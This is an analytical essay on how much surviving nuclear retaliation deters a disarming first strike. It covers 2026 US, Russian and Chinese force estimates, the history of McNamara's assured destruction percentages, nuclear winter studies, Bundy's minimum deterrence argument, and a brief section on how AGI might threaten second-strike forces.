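# How Much Surviving Retaliation Deters a Disarming Nuclear First Strike

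## First strikes, retaliation and the forces that must survive

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. The threat works only if the defender can still retaliate after being attacked. A state that could destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons in a single strike would have little reason to fear them, however many the rival had. Strategists therefore distinguish a state's whole arsenal from its second-strike force, the weapons it could still fire after a first strike. Deterrence depends on the second-strike force, which can be a small fraction of the arsenal.

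A nuclear-armed state can aim at an enemy's cities or at the enemy's nuclear weapons. Attacks on cities kill people and destroy industry, and most threats of retaliation are ultimately threats to attack cities. Attacks on an opponent's nuclear weapons and their command are called counterforce. A disarming first strike is a counterforce attack meant to leave the victim unable to retaliate to any serious degree. The attacker's task is much harder than the victim's, because the attacker must find hundreds of launchers, some of them moving and hidden, and hit nearly all of them in a short time. To retaliate, the victim needs only some working weapons and a list of cities, which are large, fixed targets.

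Strategists disagree about how many working weapons must survive a first strike to deter it. They use the term "unacceptable damage" for the level of expected harm at which a leader will not attack, whatever the potential gain. Nobody can measure that level directly. Robert McNamara, US defence secretary for most of the 1960s, defined it as the destruction of a set share of the enemy's population and industry. Others have argued that a sane leader would not risk a few nuclear explosions on cities, or perhaps even one.

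### What carries the weapons, and what protects it

Long-range nuclear weapons sit in silos, on trucks, in submarines or at bomber bases.

A silo is a reinforced underground tube that holds one intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). Satellites can easily find silos, so their owner protects them partly with concrete, which forces an attacker to land a warhead close by, and partly by building many of them. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) describes China's new desert fields, where the silos are about three kilometres apart, so an attacker has to use at least one warhead on each. The owner can also launch on warning, which means firing the missiles after detecting an attack and before it lands.

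Road-mobile launchers are large trucks that carry and fire a missile. They survive by moving and by hiding under netting, under bridges or in tunnels. A truck parked in its garrison is as easy to hit as a building, so it has to leave before the attack arrives.

Submarines at sea are hard to find because radar barely penetrates water. Searchers have to listen for a quiet vessel in tens of millions of square miles of noisy ocean, as Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace explained on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Submarines in port lack this protection.

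A bomber on the ground is easy to destroy and its airfield's location is known, so its best defence is to leave. Since 2019 American crews have practised scattering to many smaller airfields, as they would in a crisis, according to *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026). On 1 June 2025 Ukrainian drones destroyed seven Tu-95 bombers that Russia had left in the open at two bases, according to *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026).

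### American, Russian and Chinese forces in 2026

Public knowledge of these arsenals is getting worse. Russia stopped supplying data after September 2022 under New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range forces, and the treaty expired in February 2026 with no successor. The standard public estimates come from one group of researchers at the Federation of American Scientists. They write both the Nuclear Notebook, a series in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and the nuclear chapter in the yearbook of SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute, so neither publication can independently confirm the other's estimates.

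The figures below are for January 2026 and come from Kristensen and Korda's SIPRI chapter *World nuclear forces* (2026). The split of Russian missiles between silos and trucks comes from the Notebook's table *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (2026). The numbers of submarines at sea are much less certain than the rest.

| | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads in the military stockpile | 3,700 | 4,400 | 620 |
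| Warheads on missiles or at operational bases | 1,770 | 1,796 | about 34 (very uncertain) |
| ICBM silos | 400 loaded, 50 empty | 126 loaded | 343, many of them empty |
| Road-mobile ICBM launchers | none | 198 | 132 |
| Missile submarines | 14 | 13 | 6 |
| Submarines usually at sea | perhaps 8–10 | no public figure | about one, sometimes none |
| Warheads for submarines | about 970 on board | about 704 on board | 72, mostly ashore |
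| Nuclear-capable bombers | 65 | about 60 | 20 |

The most striking entry is China's 34. China stores nearly all its warheads separately from their missiles, so on an ordinary day it could fire very few. Kristensen and colleagues think this matters less than it seems to, because an attack on China would probably follow weeks of tension or conventional war, giving crews time to fit the warheads. They also argue that China's launchers are in tunnels spread across such a large mountainous area that even a large nuclear power could not stop some of them from firing back. But the argument depends on warning, since a surprise attack would meet a much weaker force than an attack three weeks into a crisis.

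The Pentagon's 2025 report on China, cited by Kristensen and colleagues, put the country's stockpile in the low 600s and projected more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. It listed 550 ICBM launchers, compared with 475 in the Notebook, but only 400 missiles for them. *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* (Liang, 2026) reported that American intelligence believes China has loaded about a third of its new silos. Kristensen and colleagues' table *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026* (2026) estimates that China has probably made around half the warheads it needs for those silos. Kristensen and colleagues found no widespread loading in commercial satellite images, though they allow that it could have happened between pictures. An attacker who cannot tell which silos are loaded has to target all of them.

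Submarines are the main part of the American second-strike force. Wolfe (2026), testifying to Congress for the Navy command responsible for the Trident missile, called them the most survivable part of the arsenal and said they carry over two-thirds of deployed US warheads. Kristensen and Korda's figures support that share for warheads on missiles (71 per cent), but it falls to 55 per cent when bombs and cruise missiles at air bases are included.

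Two of the 14 American boats are usually in long overhaul, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* also assumes 12 operational boats, with around 1,000 warheads. One or two of those 12 are normally in shorter maintenance, which leaves ten or eleven. The figure of eight to ten at sea comes from PolicyRisk, a much weaker source, but is consistent with that limit. Each boat has 20 missiles with four or five warheads each, for a total of 80 to 100 warheads. Winter-Levy's "as many as 200" is too high for today's submarines, but he is still right that one boat that escapes can destroy a great many cities.

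Russia has about two of its 13 submarines in refit at any time, and the rest can launch their missiles within minutes. China is far weaker at sea. The Pentagon describes China's submarine patrols as "near-continuous", which Kristensen and colleagues take to mean that a boat is at sea some of the time. Satellite images from 8 March 2026 showed all six boats in port or at the shipyard. The boats are noisy, and their missiles cannot reach the continental United States from the South China Sea. For now, China's ability to strike back at American cities depends on its missiles in silos and on trucks.

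Three smaller arsenals matter for what follows, and Kristensen and Korda give figures for each:

- Britain has about 225 warheads and four submarines, with one boat always at sea carrying about 40.
- France has about 290 warheads, 240 of them for its four submarines and the rest for aircraft.
- North Korea has assembled perhaps 60 warheads, out of enough material for at least 90, and keeps them in storage.

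### From stockpile to arriving warhead

An attacker who destroyed everything in port would cut Britain's arsenal from 225 warheads to about 40 without finding a single submarine at sea. Of those 40, only the arriving warheads would punish the attacker. An arriving warhead is one that survives the first strike, leaves its launcher, penetrates any defences and explodes on its target.

To retaliate, a state's nuclear forces must first survive the attack. Hardening, moving and hiding them all help. The state can instead launch its missiles on warning, before the attacker's warheads reach the silos, but only if sensors detect the attack and leaders decide within minutes. The Pentagon believes China is moving to such a posture and counts about five Chinese early-warning satellites. Kristensen and colleagues reply that the same preparations would also suit a state that only wanted to disperse its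 forces quickly.

Next, the crew has to receive an order. In the United States only the president can give it. In Russia, according to Kristensen and colleagues, three officials probably hold the briefcases that can authorise a launch, and President Putin needs one of the other two to sign with him. Russia also keeps a few missiles that carry transmitters instead of warheads, apparently to broadcast launch codes if the normal channels fail.

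A missile that survives a first strike must still launch. In early 2024 American intelligence reported that corruption had left some Chinese silos with lids that did not open properly. That spring, covers appeared over more than 30 silos at one field, and Kristensen and colleagues think crews were repairing them. An attacker might never learn of such a fault and could not safely count on one.

After launch, the warhead has to get through missile defences, and missiles can carry decoys to help it. Russia's heavy SS-18 has room for 14 objects but carries at most ten warheads, and analysts believe the other four places hold decoys. Finally, the warhead has to explode in the right place, which takes little precision when the target is a city. The most numerous American submarine warhead yields 90 kilotons, several times as much as the Hiroshima bomb.

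The number of retaliatory warheads that explode is the size of the original force multiplied by the fraction that gets through each step. In a hypothetical example, a first strike destroys 90 per cent of a force of 500 warheads, leaving 50. Orders reach four-fifths of the surviving weapons (40), and nine-tenths of those launch (36). Defences stop a quarter of them (27), and one in nine of the rest fails to explode. The attacker has done well at every stage and still suffers 24 nuclear explosions. Averages like these also don't show how unevenly the losses can fall. A submarine's warheads all survive or are all lost together, so two strikes with the same expected result can end very differently.

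### Why the question has returned

Interest in disarming strikes has revived because of artificial intelligence. AI's role in nuclear forces is still modest. Kristensen and Korda report that its main use in command systems is assumed to be support work such as maintenance, training and routine monitoring. The worry is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue that whether AGI breaks nuclear deterrence matters more than which country builds it first. Even a state with a vast technological lead cannot safely invade a nuclear-armed rival if deterrence holds, but it could dictate terms if deterrence fails.

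Goldstein and Salib are unsure about the AI writer Leopold Aschenbrenner's claim that superintelligent systems could find an enemy's nuclear weapons with better sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. They point out that nuclear weapons are old and simple technology, and that the American ones are split among silos, bombers and submarines, with no network through which an intruder could reach the weapons themselves. But they concede that an AI might break into the systems that transmit launch orders. This matters because a weapon that never receives its order deters no better than a destroyed one.

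Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official who appeared with Winter-Levy on the 80,000 Hours podcast, listed three ways to defeat retaliation: destroying the weapons, cutting the command networks or intercepting the missiles. Both guests doubt that AI will soon do any of these well enough. They argue partly that the defender will respond with measures such as decoys and jamming, but this argument weakens if AI advances faster than the defender can adapt. Lalwani added that even with better sensors, a president told by an AI system that it had located every Chinese nuclear weapon would still have to decide whether to believe it.

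Expectations alone could make war more likely, even before anyone has such a capability. Goldstein and Salib suggest that a country with AGI might attack before its rivals catch up. A rival that expects to lose its deterrent also has a reason to attack while it still can. That would be preventive war, which a state starts to stop another from becoming stronger later.

Whether either side could rationally launch a disarming first strike depends on how much retaliation would deter a leader who believes the stakes are high enough to consider one. The less retaliation the leader would accept, the closer to perfect the attack must be. A leader willing to lose ten cities could attack with a few launchers unaccounted for, but one unwilling to lose any would have to account for every submarine, truck and silo, or be sure of stopping whatever they fired.

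## Assured destruction: a share of a country's people and industry

In the early 1960s the US Air Force kept asking for more missiles, and the Pentagon had no agreed way of deciding how many were enough. McNamara had already ruled out both a full first-strike capability and "minimum deterrence", the policy of keeping only enough survivable weapons to destroy a small number of cities. The forces he recommended in 1961 lay between the two, according to *Memorandum from Maj. Smith to Gen. Taylor, October 21*. He rejected minimum deterrence because he wanted to be able to hit important military targets if deterrence failed. In a speech at Ann Arbor in June 1962, he proposed that in a nuclear war the US should mainly attack the enemy's forces and spare its cities.

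That aim set no limit on how many missiles the United States needed, since every missile the Soviet Union built became another target. In an interview quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD* (2001), William Kaufmann, a close adviser to McNamara, recalled that after the speech the leaders of Strategic Air Command, which ran the Air Force's bombers and ICBMs, asked for about 10,000 Minuteman missiles. He said McNamara kept asking him where the ceiling was.

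McNamara defined "assured destruction" as the ability to destroy a set share of a rival's people and industry even after absorbing an attack. This standard put a ceiling on the retaliation required. A rival can build many more silos in a few years but not many more cities, so the number of warheads that must reach their targets stays roughly level.

### The percentages, 1963 to 1968

Histories of the standard usually start with destroying about a quarter of the Soviet population and two-thirds of Soviet industry. Michael Krepon's *Assured Destruction* (Arms Control Wonk, 2011) gives McNamara's first version as 25 to 30 per cent of the population and two-thirds of industry, and his later version as 20 to 25 per cent and half. An even earlier version set a lower figure for industry, so that figure rose before it fell.

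The earlier version dates from 13 November 1963. The budget director, Kermit Gordon, summarised it for the new president in *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9*. Under it, American forces striking second should be able to destroy 150 Soviet cities, 30 per cent of the population (68 million people), half of industry, and the government and military controls.

On 3 December 1964 McNamara sent Johnson the Department of Defense's *Recommended FY 1966-1970 Programs for Strategic Offensive Forces*. He now wrote that killing a quarter of the Soviet Union's people (55 million) and destroying more than two-thirds of its industry would end it as a national society. He called this "intolerable punishment to any industrialized nation", but conceded that nobody could say precisely how much destruction deterrence required. The 55 million deaths were 23 per cent, not a quarter, of the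 240 million people assumed in the memorandum's tables.

In the next year's memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Recommended FY 1967-71 Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* (1965), McNamara wrote that "we cannot and need not state with precision" what level of destruction would deter. He also changed how the Pentagon measured Soviet industry. The old index included a separate measure of war industries, which were concentrated in a few places, so a small attack appeared to destroy a great deal. The new index counted only gross industrial product, so the same attack appeared to destroy a smaller share. Some of the later fall from two-thirds to a half may therefore reflect only the change of index.

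In *Mutual Deterrence*, his San Francisco speech of 18 September, McNamara (1967) said that 400 weapons averaging over a megaton each could destroy more than a third of the Soviet Union's population and half of its industry. The best-known version of the standard, 20 to 25 per cent of the population and half of industry, comes from *How Much Is Enough?* (1971) by Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, who worked in the Pentagon's Systems Analysis Office. The *Editorial Note* from the State Department's Office of the Historian says that McNamara had used the same figures in his yearly statements to Congress, and cites the one he prepared on 22 January 1968.

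| Date | Population killed | Industry destroyed | Status of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 November 1963 | 30% (68 million) | 50% | Objective, along with 150 cities and the government |
| 3 December 1964 | 25% (55 million) | over two-thirds | Level McNamara thought sufficient |
| 1 November 1965 | no fixed share | no fixed share | Costs assume 400 delivered one-megaton warheads |
| 18 September 1967 | over a third | 50% | Predicted effect of 400 weapons |
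| 22 January 1968 | 20–25% | 50% | Standard as Enthoven and Smith later reported it |

### What 400 megatons would do

The Pentagon's analysts wanted a common unit for warheads of different sizes. Adding up explosive yields does not work for city targets, because a bomb ten times as powerful does not flatten ten times the area. The radius of blast damage grows with the cube root of the yield, and the area grows with the square of the radius. Analysts therefore count equivalent megatons:

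EMT = N × Y^(2/3)

Here N is the number of warheads and Y is the yield of each in megatons. The 90-kiloton warhead that most American submarine missiles carry today counts as 0.09^(2/3), or about 0.2, equivalent megatons. Five of these warheads can flatten about as much area as a single one-megaton bomb, with less than half the yield. A submarine with 80 to 100 of them carries 16 to 20 equivalent megatons.

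The table below compares two Pentagon estimates of Soviet losses. The first comes from the Department of Defense memorandum of December 1964, and its population percentages are calculated here using the memorandum's assumed population of 240 million. The second is the table in Enthoven and Smith's book, which assumed a population of 247 million in 1972. Both count only arriving warheads.

| Delivered one-megaton warheads | Killed (1964 estimate) | Industry destroyed (1964) | Killed (Enthoven and Smith) | Industry destroyed (Enthoven and Smith) |
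|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 million (10%) | 50% | 37 million (15%) | 59% |
| 200 | 46 million (19%) | 65% | 52 million (21%) | 72% |
| 400 | 68 million (28%) | 74% | 74 million (30%) | 76% |
| 800 | 94 million (39%) | 77% | 96 million (39%) | 77% |
| 1,200 | 109 million (45%) | 79% | 109 million (44%) | 77% |
| 1,600 | 118 million (49%) | 80% | 116 million (47%) | 77% |

Returns diminish because the attacker runs out of large cities. According to the 1964 memorandum, the hundred largest Soviet cities held about 24 per cent of the population and 64 per cent of industry, while the next hundred added only six percentage points of population and nine of industry. Beyond about 850 warheads, the remaining targets were towns of fewer than 20,000 people. McNamara's figures of a quarter of the population and two-thirds of industry may have come from this count, since they are close to the shares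 held by the hundred largest cities.

Americans lived closer together than Soviet citizens did. Their ten largest urban areas held about a quarter of the population, so an enemy could kill the same percentage with far fewer weapons. The Pentagon estimated that 100 Soviet warheads would kill 88 million Americans, or 42 per cent. Those warheads were ten times as powerful as the American ones, but McNamara attributed the toll more to crowded cities than to bigger bombs.

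On the 1964 estimates, 200 delivered warheads would fall just short of destroying a quarter of the Soviet population and two-thirds of Soviet industry, while 400 would exceed both levels. Doubling the number to 800 would destroy about ten more percentage points of the population and three more of industry. Four hundred then became the planning figure, and McNamara used it to cost the 1965 programme. In February 1966 he told a Senate committee that this many warheads over Soviet cities would be "a completely adequate deterrent", as the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War* (1966) records. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, his staff planned for bombers, land-based missiles and submarines each to have enough warheads to deliver 400 megatons, so the actual force had a threefold margin in addition to its other margins.

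Enthoven and Smith's figures suggest that a planner looking for value for money could have defended either 200 or 400 delivered megatons. With 200, the United States would already kill 21 per cent of the Soviet population and destroy 72 per cent of industry, which meets the lower end of their standard. Industrial damage levels off at about that point, but deaths have no clear levelling-off point: each warhead in the second hundred kills about 150,000 people, each of the next 200 kills 110,000, and each of the next 400 kills 55,000. These figures can help show when another missile stops being worth its price to the Pentagon, but not how much damage would deter Soviet leaders.

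### A rule for refusing missiles

The records best fit the view that assured destruction was mainly a rule for deciding which weapons not to buy. McNamara presented it as a theory of what would deter the Soviet Union, and many of his critics thought it was a plan to bomb cities.

Carl Kaysen, deputy to Kennedy's national security adviser McGeorge Bundy, wrote a critique of McNamara's draft of 31 August 1963. The Office of the Historian has published the text, and its *October 1963* lists the critique under 25 October. Kaysen noted that the Pentagon had justified its missile force differently each year, with counterforce in 1961, damage limitation in 1962 and assured destruction in 1963. Damage limitation meant destroying or intercepting as many enemy weapons as possible, on the view that reducing losses matters even when some are certain. The proposed number of missiles changed little, from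 1,987 to 2,163 to 1,972, even though American estimates of the number of Soviet targets had fallen.

Kaysen suggested that McNamara might simply have settled on the smallest force the armed services would accept. He predicted that if anyone pressed the point, Enthoven would "change the rationale of the DOD figures without changing the figures".

The draft contained a table of the damage various forces could do to the Soviet Union in a pessimistic case. With 1,200 Minuteman missiles, the number McNamara wanted, the United States would kill 30 per cent of the population and destroy 51 per cent of industry. In November, McNamara set the objective at 30 per cent of the population and 50 per cent of industry. It looks very much as if he fitted the standard to a force he had already chosen, though the match could be a coincidence.

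The pessimistic case combined six separate unfavourable conditions, including better Soviet defences, a larger Soviet force and less reliable American missiles. Kaysen pointed out that even if each had a 50 per cent chance, all six would occur together less than 2 per cent of the time. Under expected conditions the 1,200 missiles would kill 71 per cent of the population and 950 would kill 68 per cent, so the argument for the last 250 missiles rested almost entirely on the pessimistic case.

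Gordon, the budget director, told Johnson that under expected conditions the United States could meet the November objective with no Minuteman missiles, using its submarines and other forces. Although he thought the programme looked excessive by that standard, he did not try to cut the force down to it. He asked only for a slower build-up, which would save $571 million in the 1965 budget request.

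A year later McNamara used the standard against the Air Force's proposed new bomber, which would have cost $8.9 billion to $11.5 billion. In the December 1964 memorandum his analysts calculated how many weapons of each type would be needed, on their own, to attack about 150 cities containing a quarter of the population and two-thirds of industry. It would take 540 Minuteman launchers, 640 submarine missiles, 160 of the existing B-52s with new missiles, or 100 of the new bombers. The new bomber was by far the most expensive option. The missiles already on order could, after absorbing a Soviet first strike, kill 105 million people and destroy 78 per cent of industry without any bombers.

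The same comparison gives an early example of the gap between weapons bought and weapons delivered. If the Soviet Union fired 300 ICBMs at the Minuteman fields and defended 15 cities against missiles, the number of launchers required rose from 540 to 950.

In 1996 Kaufmann called assured destruction "a device to try to fend off the Air Force, primarily" and "a white lie". He was speaking three decades later, when the doctrine had few supporters, but Kaysen had suspected much the same in 1963. Bundy later wrote, in a passage that Arms Control Wonk quotes, that McNamara chose 1,000 Minuteman missiles because Congress would find the number acceptably large, not because he could show that he needed them. The Air Force's alternatives ranged from 2,400 to 10,000. So McNamara used the percentages to justify refusing a much larger force, not to determine how many missiles to build.

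### Where the weapons were aimed

Assured destruction was always the smaller part of the war plan. In the tables Kaysen reviewed, a force with 1,200 Minuteman missiles that struck second would hit 215 urban and industrial targets, 649 high-urgency targets (a class that included missile launchers and bomber bases), and 367 other military targets. In the December 1964 memorandum, McNamara argued that firing everything at Soviet cities would be a poor use of the force if deterrence failed. He wanted to use the warheads beyond about the first 400 to reduce the damage to the United States by hitting Soviet weapons that had not yet been launched.

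President Eisenhower ruled out preventive war, but an option to strike Soviet military targets first, on warning of an attack, became standard in American planning, according to the National Security Archive's *US Nuclear War Plan Option Sought Destruction* (2018).

James Schlesinger, defence secretary in 1974, wrote in the Department of Defense report for fiscal 1975 that American doctrine had long included attacks on military targets alone, but that assured destruction had "dominated our rhetoric". The Pentagon had sized its forces against a larger Soviet threat than it expected, and planners assigned the resulting surplus of warheads to targets outside cities.

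General Russell Dougherty, a former head of Strategic Air Command, told Air & Space Forces Magazine, "We never targeted cities." That is too sweeping, since the National Security Archive describes an option in the war plan for destroying the Soviet Union and China as viable societies. Even attacks on military targets would have killed tens of millions of Soviet civilians, according to the magazine.

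A leader deciding whether to attack the United States would have cared more about what its surviving weapons could do than about its stated doctrine. Weapons aimed at silos and airfields can also destroy cities, and those that survive a first strike may have few other targets worth hitting, because the attacker will already have emptied some of its silos.

### Whose idea of unacceptable?

Enthoven and Smith wrote that the percentages came from a "judgment" that the defence secretary had reached and that the president, Congress and apparently the public had accepted. McNamara based his argument on what would end a "national society", not on anything Soviet leaders had said or done about the losses they would risk. When the Pentagon did consider Soviet thinking, it assumed that it matched its own. The Department of Defense's *Production and Deployment of the NIKE-X* (1966), a draft memorandum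 on missile defence, attributed to the Soviet Union "essentially the same requirement" for assured destruction.

The Pentagon used a much lower threshold for unacceptable American losses. The August 1963 draft considered whether the United States could build a force able to strike first and escape serious retaliation. It concluded that even 1,950 Minuteman missiles and $80 billion of defences could not prevent "an unacceptably high level" of American casualties, which it put at 30 million, or about 14 per cent of the population projected for 1970. In the same year McNamara wanted to be able to kill 68 million Soviet citizens, or 30 per cent. If Soviet leaders had shared the Pentagon's threshold, roughly 100 delivered megatons would have deterred them, a quarter of the planning figure.

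By 1965 the analysts had estimated that, even with $35.7 billion of defences, shelters and extra missiles, the United States could strike first in 1975 and still lose 20 to 30 million people. McNamara turned such programmes down. The Joint Chiefs of Staff noted that he told Congress they would never reduce losses enough for survival "in any meaningful sense". He plainly did not think a first strike was worth planning for if 20 million Americans would die, though his refusal is an imprecise measure of the losses he would have tolerated, because he also expected the Soviet Union to offset the defences by building more missiles at lower cost. The military officials who briefed Kennedy in September 1963 also saw no way to avoid unacceptable damage.

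McNamara set the bar higher for the enemy because he wanted to deter a Soviet leader in a crisis as well as a calm one. In a later memorandum, *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, he wrote that the capability should hold back an aggressor even in a crisis, when the alternatives might otherwise push him into starting a nuclear war. Schlesinger gave the same explanation in 1974. He said officials in the 1960s had talked of killing between a fifth and a third of the population and destroying between half and three-quarters of industry, partly because more damage cost too much and partly because they feared that much less might not stop "irrational or desperate leaders".

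This makes the standard a deliberate overestimate. It sets a level of retaliation that should be enough to deter almost anyone, but McNamara never offered evidence that less would fail. An attacker therefore cannot conclude that losing 10 per cent of its people would be acceptable just because the Pentagon once asked for the ability to kill 25 per cent. Bundy thought leaders would refuse to accept even a small fraction of those losses.

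Schlesinger worried about a different weakness. If the enemy destroyed much of the American force but kept enough weapons in reserve to destroy American cities, a president who then carried out the threat would be inviting the loss of those cities. Schlesinger therefore doubted that the threat was believable, especially when the enemy had attacked an ally. No number of surviving warheads can fully remove this doubt, because it is about whether the president would retaliate at all. The doubt is weaker after an attack on the United States itself, because a strike large enough to disarm the country would already have killed a great many people, and an attacker could hardly count on restraint.

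The same percentage also means very different numbers of deaths in countries of different sizes. A quarter of today's American population is about 85 million people. A quarter of China's is about 350 million, more than the entire population of the United States. A Chinese leader is unlikely to dismiss the loss of 85 million people because they were only 6 per cent of the population.

### Fire, famine and a smaller Russia

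The Pentagon's death tolls included deaths from fallout but left out a good deal else. The 1964 table assumed that the Soviet population had little protection against fallout. With a nationwide shelter programme, 400 warheads would have killed 51 million people, or 21 per cent of the population, instead of 68 million, which was below McNamara's own mark of a quarter. *Damage Limiting* (1964), a Department of Defense study of how to protect both countries' people and industry, even adjusted the value of shelters for the radiation that survivors would absorb over a lifetime.

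Fire is the clearest omission. The same study focused on blast and fallout, and excluded high-altitude explosions designed to increase the heat reaching the ground because such attacks were considered less reliable. In *Whole World on Fire* (2004), the sociologist Lynn Eden showed that American planners routinely left fire out of their damage calculations for decades because they considered blast predictable and fire unpredictable, even though a large weapon over a city could burn a wider area than it knocked down. Leaving fire out was prudent for estimating how much damage was certain, but it made estimates of the damage an attacker should expect too low.

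The industrial figures had a similar gap. They measured only the share of capacity that bombs would destroy directly, but a factory that survives is little use without electricity, fuel, railways or workers.

In 2001 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group with its own nuclear weapons researchers, redid McNamara's calculation for post-Soviet Russia in *The US Nuclear War Plan*. It found that 51 warheads of 475 kilotons could threaten a quarter of the population. By the formula above, that is about 31 equivalent megatons, less than a tenth of McNamara's planning figure. Russia has far fewer people than the Soviet Union had, and most of them live in cities. The comparison is inexact because the group counted people threatened by a weapon's effects, which is a looser test than counting people killed. Still, it estimated that the 192 warheads a fully loaded American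 submarine could then carry would kill or injure more than 50 million people. It also found that threatening a quarter of the population would take 124 warheads in the United States and 368 in China.

Smoke could kill far more people than the explosions, and no calculation in the 1960s included it. If enough soot from burning cities rises into the stratosphere, above the rain that would wash it out, it can block sunlight for years and ruin harvests around the world. In a 2022 paper in *Nature Food*, Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues assumed an amount of soot for each of six wars of different sizes, then used models of crops and fisheries to estimate how the resulting weather would affect the food supply. In the smallest war, India and Pakistan explode 100 warheads of about Hiroshima's size and put five million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere. About 27 million people die directly,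 and by the end of the second year the world lacks food for another 255 million. In the largest war, between the United States and Russia, 150 million tonnes of soot leave more than five billion people without food.

Those totals assume that countries stop trading food. They also depend on how much soot rises high into the atmosphere, which is the most disputed step and one that nobody can settle by experiment. A team at Los Alamos led by Jon Reisner simulated the fire from one of those smaller warheads in 2018 and found that little soot would climb high enough to affect the climate. Robock's group replied that Reisner had modelled an American suburb, with far less to burn than a dense Asian city.

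*Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a US National Academies study requested by Congress, found large uncertainties at every step, from the number of weapons and their targets to how much material would burn, how high the smoke would rise, and how farms and societies would cope. It did not estimate a death toll. Later in 2025, Yuning Shi and colleagues at Penn State published a more detailed model of maize alone. In it, world production fell by about 7 per cent with five million tonnes of soot and by about 80 per cent with 150 million, which broadly agrees with earlier work. But they too assumed an amount of soot, so the agreement does not help settle the dispute about fires.

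An attacker's own weapons would help cause this damage. Missile silos in deserts and farmland have little around them to burn, so a strike confined to them might make little smoke. But a disarming strike would also have to hit submarine bases, airfields and command centres, which are often near cities. Each retaliatory warhead that then set fire to one of the attacker's cities would add to the smoke over the attacker's farmland.

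## The argument that a few arriving warheads are enough

McGeorge Bundy was national security adviser while McNamara was setting his damage percentages at the Pentagon. In October 1969, three years after leaving government, Bundy argued in the *Foreign Affairs* essay "To Cap the Volcano" that a tiny fraction of that damage would deter any real political leader.

*Revealed Preference and the Minimum Requirements of Nuclear Deterrence* (Boyd, 2016) quotes the central passage, in which Bundy saw "an enormous gulf" between what leaders think about nuclear weapons and what analysts assume in simulated wars. Analysts could call tens of millions of deaths acceptable, but Bundy wrote that a leader would recognise in advance that bringing "even one hydrogen bomb on one city" of his own country was a catastrophic blunder. *The Nuclear Seduction* (Schwartz and Derber, 1989) quotes the rest of the sentence,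 in which Bundy called ten bombs on ten cities "a disaster beyond history" and a hundred on a hundred cities unthinkable. It also quotes Herbert York, a physicist and former senior Pentagon official, who thought one to ten bombs were enough to deter whenever people were deciding rationally.

Bundy still held this view in 1978, when he told a Harvard audience that American defence required "something much less" than parity or assured destruction, according to The Harvard Crimson.

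The argument has four steps:

1. A handful of warheads can destroy a handful of cities.
2. No political gain is worth that to a national leader.
3. Leaders know this before they decide.
4. An attacker can never be sure of destroying every enemy weapon, so a handful may always arrive.

Bundy's followers conclude that even a small chance of a few survivors deters. That needs one more assumption, which they rarely state. Suppose a leader values the gain from a successful strike at G and the loss from retaliation at L, and thinks retaliation has probability p. On a simple expected-value calculation the leader holds back when

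p × L > G, or p > G/L

If losing a city is a hundred times as bad for the attacker as the gain from striking first is good, a 1 per cent chance of retaliation is enough to deter the strike. If the loss is only five times as bad, the chance has to exceed 20 per cent. A small chance of retaliation therefore deters only if the attacker values the city far more than the gain.

Two American political scientists, Kenneth Waltz and Robert Jervis, built general theories on similar reasoning. In *Nuclear Myths and Political Realities*, Waltz (1990) called nuclear weapons "a tremendous force for peace" and argued that an aggressor risks defeat in a conventional war but its own destruction in a nuclear one. He asked what objective could be worth risking Vladivostok, Novosibirsk and Tomsk when nobody could promise that Moscow would not follow. In The National Interest's *Is Nuclear Zero the Best Option?*,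 he wrote that arsenals could shrink to very small numbers without changing military relations between states, but only if they stayed "at or above the second-strike level".

Jervis argued in *The Illogic of American Nuclear Strategy* (1984) and *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989) that military superiority no longer keeps a country safe. An army once had to beat the enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities, but with nuclear weapons the losing side can destroy the winner's cities too. Jervis was writing about superpowers that could each destroy the other's whole society after absorbing a first strike. His theory did not depend on one or two warheads being enough to deter an attack, and it supports Bundy's one-city claim only indirectly.

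### Force size, leaders' minds and the attacker's doubts

Minimum deterrence is a policy about how many weapons to keep. Existential deterrence is a claim about why leaders hold back. A third idea, first-strike uncertainty, is that an attacker is deterred because it cannot rule out that some of its target's weapons will survive. People who hold one of these views often hold the others, but each can be true without the rest.

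Minimum deterrence had opponents from the start, especially in the US Air Force. When *Air Force Magazine* reprinted an essay on deterrence by Albert Wohlstetter of the RAND Corporation in 1959, the magazine's editor, John Loosbrock, used his introduction to attack people who believed that "you can't blow a man's brains out twice". He thought the policy was popular because it was cheap.

Supporters of this argument have never agreed on a number. Keith Payne, a longstanding critic, found proposals ranging from "several" weapons to hundreds, in Strategic Studies Quarterly's *2016 United States Strategic Command Deterrence Symposium* (2016). One, from 2010, proposed 311. The numbers differ partly because some count weapons held and others count warheads delivered. One proposal quoted in *Minimum Deterrence*, a critique of such plans, held that fewer than a hundred delivered warheads could destroy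 any country's society and economy, but would have kept up to a few hundred survivable weapons to allow for losses. Forsyth, who favours a small force, calculates that a state with 100 weapons that lost half of them could still strike back about 50 times. But a disarming strike that destroyed only half its targets would have failed badly, and one that destroyed 95 per cent would leave the same state with five weapons. A planner who believes that one arriving warhead is enough to deter could therefore still want a stockpile of a thousand.

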